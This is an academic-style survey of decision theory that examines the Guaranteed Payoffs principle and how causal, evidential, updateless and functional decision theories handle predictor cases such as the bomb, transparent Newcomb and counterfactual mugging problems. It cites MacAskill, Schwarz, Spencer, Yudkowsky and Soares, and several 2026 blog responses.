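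A more common defense is that no sensible agent is completely certain of what she will do, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a further example, in which the agent must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up if she learns that a cosmic ray has changed her choice. Suppose she almost always takes the $1, so that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her.

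| | No ray | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Take $1 | $1 | −$999 |
| Take $100 | $100 | −$900 |

The agent doesn't control the rays, and the $100 bill is $99 better than the $1 whether or not they strike. But given that she takes the $100, she is certain to have been struck, so she values it at −$900, while she values the $1 at about $1 because, given that she takes it, she has almost certainly not been struck. She therefore takes the $1 "for fear of cosmic rays". This does not violate Guaranteed Payoffs, since she isn't quite certain that no ray will strike, but she is so close to certain that this defense is weak.

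### Near-certainty

The cosmic ray example bears on MacAskill's suggestion that one could frame similar principles for near-certainty. Suppose an agent's credence that the state is not k* is a tiny number ε. A causal decision theorist uses ε to evaluate every act, so for given stakes she will choose as if she were certain once ε is small enough. An evidential decision theorist uses her credence conditional on the act, which can be as high as ε / C(a). If she thinks she is very unlikely to do a, a negligible doubt about the state can become large when she supposes that she does it.

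This can happen in the bomb case itself. Suppose that when the left box is empty, the agent has a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeming to see a bomb there and a matching note. Suppose too that she initially thought she was equally likely to take Left or Right if she seemed to see a bomb. Now she seems to see one. Almost everyone who does takes Right, so she thinks there is only about a one-in-a-trillion chance that the bomb isn't real.

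Next she supposes that she takes Left. Either the predictor made an error, which happens once in a trillion trillion cases, or the box is empty and she is hallucinating the bomb, which happens once in a trillion. The second is a trillion times more probable, so her credence in a real bomb, given that she takes Left, is about 10⁻¹². Left is then worth about −1,000,000 × 10⁻¹² = −0.000001, and she takes it to save $100. A causal decision theorist with the same beliefs values Left at almost exactly −1,000,000 and pays the $100.

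Evidential decision theory thus supports MacAskill's verdict on the bomb case when the agent is certain of the bomb, but not always when she is only nearly certain. A principle for near-certainty strong enough to rule out taking Left here would count against evidential as well as functional decision theory. Of the two standard theories, only causal decision theory supports the more realistic version of his objection.

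### Certainty about the state and certainty about outcomes

MacAskill's condition about states matters in an ordinary Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, where the agent knows what each act will leave her with but not whether the million is there. As *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) calculates, one box is then worth $1,000,000 to an evidential decision theorist, and both boxes are worth $1,000. Two definitions of certainty need separating here:

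- State certainty: there is some state k with C(k) = 1.
- Outcome certainty: for each act a, there is some outcome o with C(o | a) = 1.

The evidential proof shows that state certainty implies outcome certainty, at least for acts of positive probability. The converse does not hold, because an undecided Newcomb agent may have a credence of one-half that the million is in the box.

If Guaranteed Payoffs required only outcome certainty, evidential decision theory could never violate it. When each act has only one possible outcome given that the agent performs it, the act's evidential value is the utility of that outcome. Causal decision theory would violate the principle in this Newcomb problem. A causal decision theorist with a credence of one-half that the opaque box contains the million values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. She therefore takes both and gets $1,000,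 as she could have foreseen.

Requiring state certainty excludes this case, and causal decision theorists can explain why it should. The agent is certain that if she takes both boxes, she will find $1,000. But she is not certain what taking both would bring about, because if the million is already there, she would get $1,001,000. MacAskill also speaks of the outcome that her actions "would bring about" when he adds certainty to the bomb case. An evidential decision theorist may think that outcome certainty is the more natural notion and that the causal theory fails an equally good test. But she has no reason to reject the principle as MacAskill states it, since she satisfies it too.

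### The argument that no uncertainty is left

The principle needs more support than the fact that two theories comply with it. MacAskill argues for it mainly from the purpose of a theory of choice. Expected utility theory tells an agent how to weigh outcomes when she does not know which she will get. If she does know, he says, there is no need to appeal to expected utility theory "in any form", because she can just take the best outcome. The principle is therefore supposed to be more secure than any theory of risk.

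MacAskill's case is stronger because causal and evidential decision theory, which disagree about much else, agree here. He adds that functional decision theory's advice about the bomb is much less plausible than the worst advice critics have found in the other two theories.

It is less clear how much this agreement proves. All the theories that agree have the agent revise her credences in light of what she has seen and then evaluate her acts by the revised credences. Updateless decision theorists object to that step. Theories that share the step can be expected to share its consequence, so their agreement isn't independent support for that consequence.

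Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs also have an argument that does not depend on counting theories. Functional decision theorists point to the good outcomes their policy brings in other circumstances, such as finding no bomb in the box. Defenders reply that those outcomes are not among the agent's options. Schwarz makes this point with a case of blackmail. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses.

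Schwarz thinks it is obvious that if you are being blackmailed and your only options are to pay $1 or be ruined, you should pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks. You are already being blackmailed, he argues, so avoiding it "isn't on the table".

He adds two stipulations in response to likely objections. The blackmailer is not infallible, so even a committed functional decision theorist could end up in this position. You are also rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. Without the second stipulation, refusing might be the better act by ordinary causal standards, because it could deter future blackmailers. Deterring a hundred who each wanted $1, for example, would save you $100, though that would hardly make ruin worthwhile.

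Schwarz, a firm critic of functional decision theory, concedes that the case is "not much of an objection" to it, because he finds it insane to refuse to pay, Yudkowsky and Soares find it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Much of the argument against functional decision theory in this area rests on a judgment that its defenders do not share. The principle states that judgment in general form but adds no separate argument for it.

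One reader argued in the comments that if the predictions were perfect, a functional decision theorist could never be in the positions where she supposedly does badly. Schwarz replied that he had meant the versions in which predictors sometimes err. He accepted that selfish functional decision theorists would often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and on that test causal decision theorists generally do better. Here too he conceded that he could not prove his test was the right one.

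### The 2026 restatement and its critics

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the argument in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay applies the same principle to the bomb without using the name Guaranteed Payoffs, and argues that the rarity of the situation is irrelevant because the agent knows she is in it.

Some functional decision theorists had objected that it was loaded for critics to ask whether one should burn to death "for no benefit". They said the benefit comes from having a decision procedure that chooses Left, because people with that procedure usually find the box empty. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the phrase is accurate, because the agent knows when she acts that no benefit will follow from taking Left.

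In the essay's second example, everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. The predictor is 99.9 percent accurate and wakes you only if it predicts that you would. You wake, and thirty years pass. Under functional decision theory, you should cut off the leg, because people with that disposition are more likely to wake. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this makes no sense, since the probability that you are awake is already 100 percent.

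One reply available in the bomb case doesn't work in this example. People who would take Left almost never see a bomb, so a functional decision theorist can say that her policy almost never harms her. But people who would cut off a leg usually have to do it, because 999 out of every 1,000 of them wake up. The same figures also support functional decision theory, since only 1 in 1,000 of the people who would keep the leg ever wakes. A reader who thinks it is worth losing a leg to live may find the example less damaging to the theory than the bomb case, where the agent dies to save $100.

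Bentham's Bulldog also answers an argument that the agent is not certain of her situation. If the predictor used a simulation, she might be the simulation, and then choosing Left would help the real person later. If she took this possibility seriously, she would not know which state she was in, and Guaranteed Payoffs would not apply. He replies first that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so she knows she is not the simulation. His second reply is that decision theorists usually assume a self-interested agent, who would not care about the real person if she were the simulation. On the first reply, if she can tell that she is conscious and lets this affect her choice, the simulation lacks something her choice depends on, which makes the predictor's near-perfect record hard to explain. The second reply works only for an agent who is selfish in that narrow sense.

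According to the essay, probably no academic decision theorist accepts functional decision theory. An earlier version allowed for one, Ben Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but according to a correction, he does not accept the theory. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply posted soon after, in July 2026, someone who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist asks to be counted as an exception.

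That reply compares the bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The attack costs the extortionist something if the company refuses to pay, so the extortionist first predicts what the company will do and leaves likely refusers alone. A company with a policy of refusing is almost never attacked. Once in a trillion trillion times, the prediction fails and the company loses its data. On this view, the loss results from a good policy and does not make the company irrational. Critics evaluate the choice in the branch where the prediction failed, while defenders evaluate the policy as a whole. The reply does not treat the word "rational" as settling which of them is correct.

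The comparison makes refusal look less strange, since refusing to pay extortionists is a familiar policy. But that policy is sensible in ordinary life partly because other extortionists may learn of it. Schwarz's second stipulation and MacAskill's case of the last person in the universe both remove that reason. A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can agree that the company should have adopted the policy and still say that it should pay once the data are encrypted and nobody will ever attack again.

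Another July 2026 response, Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, concedes more to the critics. Schmied describes the debate as an impasse and proposes getting around it by having people commit now to acting in whatever ways it would have been good to commit to beforehand. They would then do what functional decision theory recommends, while allowing that some of those acts are irrational. Schmied does not favor this framing and thinks it fails, but anyone who adopted it could keep Guaranteed Payoffs as a norm of rational choice and still take Left.

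### Spencer's Guaranteed Principle

Guaranteed Payoffs is easy to confuse with the Guaranteed Principle, which Spencer uses to argue against causal decision theory. Guaranteed Payoffs is about which act to choose when one knows the state, while Spencer's principle is about which decision one would rather face and can apply when the state is unknown.

A decision *guarantees* $n if the agent knows that some particular option in it would yield $n. It *forces* $n if she knows that every option in it would yield $n. Under the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent who cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees $n to one that forces a smaller amount.

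Spencer derives this view from the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. She prefers a decision whose only option pays $40 to one whose only option pays $35. Adding options to the first decision cannot make it worse for her, because she can ignore them and take the guaranteed $40. So she should prefer the enlarged decision to the one whose only option pays $35. The idea is meant only for perfectly rational agents who expect to remain so, since someone with a brain lesion that made her pick the worst available option would have good reason to want fewer options.

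The argument against causal decision theory starts from a case called The Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope contains $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has put $100 in the boxes. If the predictor foresaw that she would take A, all $100 is in B. If the predictor foresaw that she would take B, all $100 is in A. If the predictor foresaw that she would take the envelope, each box holds $50.

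| | $100 in A | $100 in B | $50 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take B | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer reports a strong intuition that the agent should take the envelope, but causal decision theory never recommends it. In every column, the payoffs of A and B add up to $100, so their causal expected utilities add up to 100 whatever the agent's credences are. At least one box therefore has an expected utility of 50 or more, against 40 for the envelope.

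None of this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which does not apply because the agent does not know where the money is. If she did know, the principle would not favor the envelope either, because at least one box is better in each of the three states. Causal decision theory would agree with the principle in all three.

The conflict with Spencer's principle appears when the agent can choose whether to face the Frustrater. In Two Rooms, she gets $35 if she enters Room 1 and faces the Frustrater if she enters Room 2. Room 2 guarantees her $40, because she knows she can take the envelope there. She should therefore strictly prefer Room 2 under the Guaranteed Principle.

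Suppose she knows that she always follows causal decision theory. Then she knows that in Room 2 she will take a box, and that the Frustrater will probably have foreseen which one. If the Frustrater is almost perfect, she expects to open an empty box, and Room 2 is worth about $0 to her. Spencer also works out a milder case. She has a credence of 0.4 that the $100 is in A, 0.4 that it is in B and 0.2 that each box holds $50. Where one box holds the whole $100, she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of picking it. Room 2 is then worth

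0.4 × (0.2 × $100) + 0.4 × (0.2 × $100) + 0.2 × $50 = $8 + $8 + $10 = $26.

That is still less than $35, so she enters Room 1. She knew when she chose that anyone could get $40 by entering Room 2 and taking the envelope. An evidential decision theorist who thought the Frustrater reliable would do this. Choosing a box would be strong evidence that it was empty, so she would enter Room 2 expecting to take the envelope.

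A causal decision theorist might reply that the agent should evaluate whole plans. The values of "enter Room 2 and take A" and "enter Room 2 and take B" add up to 100, so at least one is worth more than $35, and the conflict disappears. But Spencer denies that such plans are options. When the agent stands outside the rooms, she can choose only which one to enter.

Schwarz defends causal decision theory against Ahmed's series of bets by treating the agent's later self as another player. Spencer accepts that defense for a similar series, in which the earlier and later selves want different things and each acts rationally. The defense does not help in Two Rooms, where both selves want the same thing. If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to contain the $100, both selves value the plans in Room 2 at $50, $50 and $40, and Room 1 at $35. She enters Room 1 even though both selves agree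 that every plan in Room 2 is better.

Spencer thinks the agent's mistake is her disposition to take a box when she meets the Frustrater, not her decision to enter Room 1. Taking the $35 is sensible given how she will behave in Room 2, but a perfectly rational agent would never need to protect herself from her own way of choosing. Spencer grants that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem might reject the Guaranteed Principle because it resembles causal dominance, but causal decision theorists cannot reject it on that ground. They would have to either accept that extra options can make a decision worse for a rational agent or give up their theory.

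## The view that the principle is false: updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless and functional decision theorists agree that burning to death is far worse than losing $100. They reject Guaranteed Payoffs because they deny that an agent should hold fixed everything she knows while she compares her options. If someone has predicted her choice, what she now sees may depend on how she chooses, so these theorists let it vary from option to option.

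### The updateless rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a large program that calls S at various points. To choose Y, S should compare how the whole program would run under each output it could return on X. This comparison includes the effects of any other process that always gives the same output as S, such as an accurate simulation of S.

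For each possible output Y, the agent estimates the probability P_Y(E) of every history E that the universe might have. It then returns the output that maximizes

Σ_E P_Y(E) × U(E)

where U(E) is the utility of the history. The agent does not set the probability of any history to zero because it conflicts with what the agent has observed. It can ignore a history in which S never receives X, but only if nothing in that history depends on what S would do with X.

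Dai's first example is a case known as counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that Omega predicts the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictions are always right, the payoffs are:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
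| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose the agent knows the coin has landed heads. Paying will leave it with nothing and refusing will leave it with $100, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to refuse. Under Dai's rule, the agent compares the averages and pays. Paying has the higher average as long as it makes the favorable prediction more likely by over one percentage point, so Omega does not need to be very good at predicting.

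Dai revised the rule in February 2010, because choosing an output for each observation separately can produce outputs that do not fit together. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, illustrates the problem with another coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, asks for a different amount. An agent that expects its counterpart to ask for $10 will ask for $10 too, although both could have had $20. The remedy is to choose a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

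EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent adopts f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value before it considers any input. When it receives X, it does whatever f* prescribes for X. McAllister remarks that an agent who remembers f* never has to calculate expected utility again.

UDT departs from Guaranteed Payoffs because the agent compares its options before it learns which state it is in. It then uses the observation only to determine which act its policy prescribes.

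### The functional rule

Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula for each theory they compare. Those for causal and functional decision theory are:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's credences, x is what she has observed, V is utility and E is an expected value. "Argmaxₐ" means "the act a for which the following quantity is greatest". G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operation sets one variable in the graph directly and recalculates everything that depends on it, leaving the rest unchanged.

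In the CDT formula, the agent varies her physical act, whereas in the FDT formula she varies the output of her decision function, and a good prediction varies with that output. The formulas also use the observation x differently. The CDT formula conditions on x, so the agent considers only cases in which she observes x. In the FDT formula, x appears only in the name of the variable that she sets. If she sees a full box, she varies what her function returns for a full box, but the formula does not require the box to stay full as she does so.

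The formula works only if someone supplies the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing one. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz thinks the problem is serious, because supposing that a function returns something other than what it does return means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which are presumably false. The dispute matters less in the case below, where they specify the graph themselves.

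### The transparent Newcomb problem

Yudkowsky and Soares take this version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's work. Both boxes are transparent, and box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if, and only if, she predicted that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. (Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only on predicting that they will pay $1,000 afterwards, has the same form.)

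Causal and evidential decision theorists hold the full box fixed. They compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires.

A functional decision theorist compares the possible outputs of her decision function for the case where she sees a full box. She also needs a credence about what the function would output if she saw an empty one. Let q be her credence that she would then take both boxes and get the $1,000 in A, rather than take only B and get nothing.

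| Output on seeing a full box | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $1,000q | $990,000 + $10q |
| Take both | B is empty: $1,000q | B is full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

Taking only B comes out at least $979,010 ahead whatever q is, so she leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see the million.

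Both standard theories give weight 1, for every act, to a state that the agent is certain of. Here she is certain that B is full, but FDT gives that state a weight of 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking both. The calculation is still a weighted average of payoffs, but the weights are not her credences about the box in front of her.

This also means that 99 percent of the weight in the table's second row falls on a case in which she never sees a full box, and so never performs the act she is evaluating. Schwarz makes the same objection using a blackmail case. He concludes that FDT cannot be a theory of what would happen if the agent performed the act, and that its defenders should stop describing it as one.

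The original paper contains two slips in these sums. Yudkowsky and Soares print $10,010 as "$110,00", which is harmless. Their formula for this problem also includes the condition OBS = full, which is not in their general formula and which they do not use in their arithmetic. The second slip matters because, with that condition, the box would stay full in both rows and FDT would obey the principle.

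An updateless agent compares four policies:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

She adopts the policy in the top row, so she too leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees that B is full. But if the predictor errs and she finds B empty, she takes both boxes, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires. The functional decision theorist does the same, so q equals 1. In this version the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so her response to an empty one affects only what she gets when B is empty.

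With these prizes and q = 1, both theories violate the principle by recommending leaving the $1,000 whenever the predictor is right more than about 50.03 percent of the time.

### Timeless decision theory

Dai devised UDT partly as a guess at Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), whose details Yudkowsky was slow to publish. Like an FDT agent, a TDT agent chooses as if she were setting her algorithm's output, but she first updates on her observations. Whether she violates Guaranteed Payoffs depends on how she treats those observations when she imagines a different output.

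In counterfactual mugging, the coin does not depend on her algorithm, so once she has seen heads, it remains heads whichever output she imagines. She keeps her $100 and complies with the principle. The transparent boxes are harder, because the contents of B depend on her algorithm through the prediction. If she holds the contents fixed, she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, takes both boxes and complies again. But if, after updating, she recalculates everything that depends on her imagined output, including the contents she has just seen, she will imagine B empty when she imagines taking both boxes. She will then take only B and break the principle.

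An agent who updates on her evidence can therefore still violate the principle. To guarantee that she complies, she must also hold what she has learned fixed while she compares her options. The known state then has weight 1 for every option, and she cannot violate the principle even if she thinks of herself as choosing the output of an algorithm.

### When the theories obey the principle

Most choices do not involve predictors, and in those choices UDT and FDT agree with Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose that the agent's policy does not affect the probability C(k) of any state, and that her payoff in each state depends only on what she does in that state. If x(k) is what she observes in state k, the value of a policy is

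EU(f) = Σₖ C(k) × u(f(x(k)), k)

Suppose she makes an observation x* that occurs only in state k*. The act her policy prescribes for x* affects only one term of this sum, C(k*) × u(f(x*), k*). If C(k*) is above zero, the best policy prescribes the act with the highest utility in k*, which is the act that Guaranteed Payoffs requires. This argument does not apply to the transparent Newcomb problem, where the policy affects the probabilities of the states, or to counterfactual mugging, where what the agent would do on heads affects her payoff on tails.

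MacAskill argued that judging by the prior gives absurd results even in everyday choices. Suppose he initially thinks he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and learns that he prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by his prior, so he argued that updateless decision theory would have him eat the sandwich he likes less. MacAskill overlooked that the theory ranks policies, as Demski pointed out in reply. Suppose the prior probability that he prefers avocado is 70 percent, and that eating the sandwich he prefers is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0. "Always take avocado" has an expected value of 0.7, while "taste both and take the one I prefer" has an expected value of 1. The updateless agent therefore follows the second policy and eats the hummus sandwich.

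Another of Dai's examples shows the same agreement over a series of observations. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the next ball will be red. It earns more for stating a high probability when the ball is red and a low one when it is white. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, as an agent who updated after every draw would do. In Dai's sample run, the red balls run out after seven draws, and the AI gives red a probability of 0 for each of the last three.

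An updateless agent facing a predictor violates Guaranteed Payoffs only if the policy of doing so has higher expected utility than the alternative. In the bomb case, let burning to death have a utility of −1,000,000 and the fee a utility of −100, as before, and let ε be the predictor's error rate. Assume that the predictor simulated an agent who saw a bomb, and that the agent will take Left for free if it is empty. Her expected loss is 1,000,000 × ε if her policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb, and 100 × (1 − ε) if her policy is to take Right on seeing one. Taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 cases. If the predictor erred once in 1,000 cases, the expected loss would be 1,000 for Left and 99.9 for Right, so an updateless agent would take Right, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires.

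Whether a functional decision theorist complies with the principle also depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not run or represent the agent's algorithm, so FDT treats the correlation as a coincidence and recommends the same act as CDT. MacAskill counts this against FDT, since most realistic predictors are more like this one than like a simulator, and one-boxing was supposed to be a main attraction of the theory. If this predictor had filled a transparent box, a functional decision theorist would take both boxes and so comply with the principle. UDT may give a different verdict because, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*, it assesses consequences as EDT does. An updateless agent might therefore take into account the correlation between her nationality and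 her policy.

The 2026 essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes this restriction part of the theory. A pragmatic functional decision theorist starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes elsewhere in the world that match her own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabeled. She can find them by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs, or running randomized trials of someone who claims to be a predictor. She departs from CDT only if she finds a probable match and can gain by acting on it. If she finds none, she follows CDT and obeys Guaranteed Payoffs.

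In Newcomb's problem, this theory recommends taking both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd human with a good gut feeling. It recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates the agent. But if the agent is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she should take one box there and both in reality. This approach doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions. Its drawback is that two agents with the same evidence and aims may have to choose differently because one is better at finding matches.

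### Can the agent know that she is real?

The August 2025 essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by denying that the agent in the bomb case knows enough for the principle to apply. It objects to MacAskill's remark that she takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. It argues that, for all she knows, she is the predictor's simulation, in which case taking Left leads to an empty box and saves $100.

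The essay compares the agent in the bomb case to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. She may open a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Opening it is worth $4,950 on average. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether she should open it "if the coin landed tails", because she can't know that it did, and critics of FDT make the same mistake when they ask what the agent should do given that the bomb is there.

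If this is right, Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply to her, but her uncertainty does not explain why she should take Left. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated, and counts the real person's losses as her own. By causal reasoning, Left is worth 0.5 × (−1,000,000) = −500,000, because she would burn if she is real. Right costs $100 either way. To favor Left, she must treat her real and simulated choices as varying together, which is the part of FDT that critics already reject. The essay accepts this and holds that she is both agents at different times and must decide for both.

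A commenter on the essay proposed a version of the story without the simulation, in which the predictor examines the agent's brain and deduces what she will do. The agent then has no particular reason to think that she is simulated, but FDT still seems to recommend Left, because the prediction depends on her decision function. This suggests that a defender of FDT must sometimes reject the principle outright.

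Another comment is that an agent could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of whatever the note predicts. Any note that truthfully reported the predictor's prediction would then make that prediction wrong, so she could not both leave truthful notes regularly and maintain her record. The transparent Newcomb problem avoids this difficulty. If an agent would take both boxes on seeing them full, the predictor can leave B empty, and nothing the agent then does will show that the prediction was wrong.

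### The argument from precommitment

The case for rejecting the principle starts from the fact that both causal and evidential decision theorists would bind themselves to take only B on seeing it full if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent Newcomb problem. Binding herself before the prediction raises an agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had. An agent who does so avoids the cost of binding herself and does not need to foresee the problem.

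They add that using the correct theory should be rational by that theory's own standards. By CDT's standards, an agent should replace CDT with another theory before she meets any more predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares think this disqualifies CDT as an account of rational choice, though some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way.

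Threats raise the same issue in a more realistic setting. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $10 and retaliating costs her another $100. Bob steals at every opportunity from people who let thefts go, but at only one in 100 opportunities from people who retaliate. Letting thefts go therefore costs Alice $10 per opportunity, while retaliating costs her an average of $1.10, so UDT recommends a policy of retaliating. But once Bob has stolen, retaliating only adds to her losses, and standard game theory counts carrying out the threat as irrational.

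A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can accept all these figures. An agent can cause the predictor to fill the box by binding herself before the prediction. Once she sees the million, leaving the $1,000 behind only loses her $1,000, so she has a reason to bind herself beforehand but not to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if she reasons like this, the predictor will foresee it, and she will probably find the box empty. That is true, but it is a reason to want to be a different kind of agent before the prediction, which the defender has already granted. The argument also needs the premise that an act is rational if it would have been rational to bind oneself to it, and the two sides disagree about that premise.

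The argument also applies only to predictions that have not yet been made, because CDT would have an agent stop using CDT for those but keep using it for predictions already made. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that in counterfactual mugging, a causal decision theorist will commit to paying if Omega has not yet scanned her for the simulation. After the scan she will refuse to commit, even before the coin lands. The predictor in the bomb case is long dead. If she made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent could never have influenced it, so causal reasoning never gave the agent a reason to commit to taking Left in the hope of finding it empty. UDT and FDT still recommend Left, so the precommitments a causal decision theorist would make do not support all of the two theories' violations of Guaranteed Payoffs.

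Schmied, who proposes a general commitment to act in whatever way it would have been good to commit to, doubts that this gap matters much in practice, because almost nobody has had their uncommitted self predicted accurately enough to be affected by it. This is a fair point about human beings, but in the bomb case the prediction is accurate by stipulation.

### The argument from utility achieved

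Yudkowsky and Soares think the precommitment argument gets its strength from a simpler argument, that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. They prefer this test to dominance, which they think proponents of each theory can define to suit that theory. Suppose 1,000 functional and 1,000 causal decision theorists face the transparent boxes, and the predictor is right about exactly 99 percent of each group.

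| | See B full | Payoff to each | See B empty | Payoff to each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Causal | 10 | $1,001,000 | 990 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among the agents who see a full box, the causal decision theorists do better by $1,000. Among those who see an empty box, the two groups do equally well. Yet the functional decision theorists are about 90 times richer on average, because far more of them see a full box. As with the patients who took the drug, one group does better overall without doing better within any category.

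Schwarz therefore replies that FDT looks better only if one's measure of success also counts the fact that its followers face different problems. He agrees that such a measure makes sense for some purposes, such as an engineer's aim of building an agent that will do well over its whole life. But even the engineer might choose another theory if someone in the agent's environment was going to punish followers of FDT.

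Bentham's Bulldog claims that such an environment already exists, because academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt FDT. A commenter replied that one could construct a world that punishes followers of any theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* develops this reply. For every problem in which someone pays $1,000,000 only to users of CDT, there is a mirror-image problem in which someone pays it only to users of FDT, so we cannot use such problems to rank the two theories.

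Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems for this reason. They consider it unfair to reward people for how they reach a decision, as a predictor would if it paid only those who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they consider it fair to reward people for what someone predicts they will do. Newcomb's predictor pays the million to anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasons, so a causal decision theorist could have had it by being someone who would take one box.

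This answers the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, but it leaves open what counts as a fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares require the outcome to depend only on the agent's behavior in that problem. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist will say Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which she cannot control. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do best. He grants that FDT does better than its rivals in many fair problems on another reading of "depends", but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

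Schwarz also describes a problem in which following FDT seems to make people worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. If he follows FDT, he will be miserable for the sake of existing, though he is certain that he already exists. A causal decision theorist in his position would remain childless and happy.

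A functional decision theorist could reply that people whose families follow FDT are more likely to be born. But that benefit comes from the father's choice, not from the son's own disposition, so FDT is harder to defend here than in a case where a predictor responds to the agent herself.

MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares use "more utility" in several senses in their paper. Sometimes it means what followers of a theory get over their lives, and sometimes the average result if an agent faced the same problem repeatedly. Elsewhere it covers only fair problems, or includes what the agent would have received in worlds where she had observed something else. He thinks they most often mean the lifetime result. But the theory that does best over a lifetime depends on the world one lives in, and for a creature with a human brain it would be a collection of rough rules rather than CDT, EDT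 or FDT.

MacAskill gives a similar answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's question about which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow. They think everyone should hope she follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill replies that it depends on what the parent knows. If long-dead predictors had filled some opaque boxes and he did not know what was inside, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she did not, he would hope she followed CDT, since she would then take everything.

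Demski defines the theory that gets the most utility as the one with the highest expected utility by the prior for the decision problem. This removes the ambiguity, and UDT does best by this measure in single-agent problems. But that follows from the definition of UDT, which is to maximize that quantity. A causal decision theorist who has seen the bomb can say just as truly that taking Right has the highest expected utility by her present credences.

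## Can a good disposition make a worse act rational?

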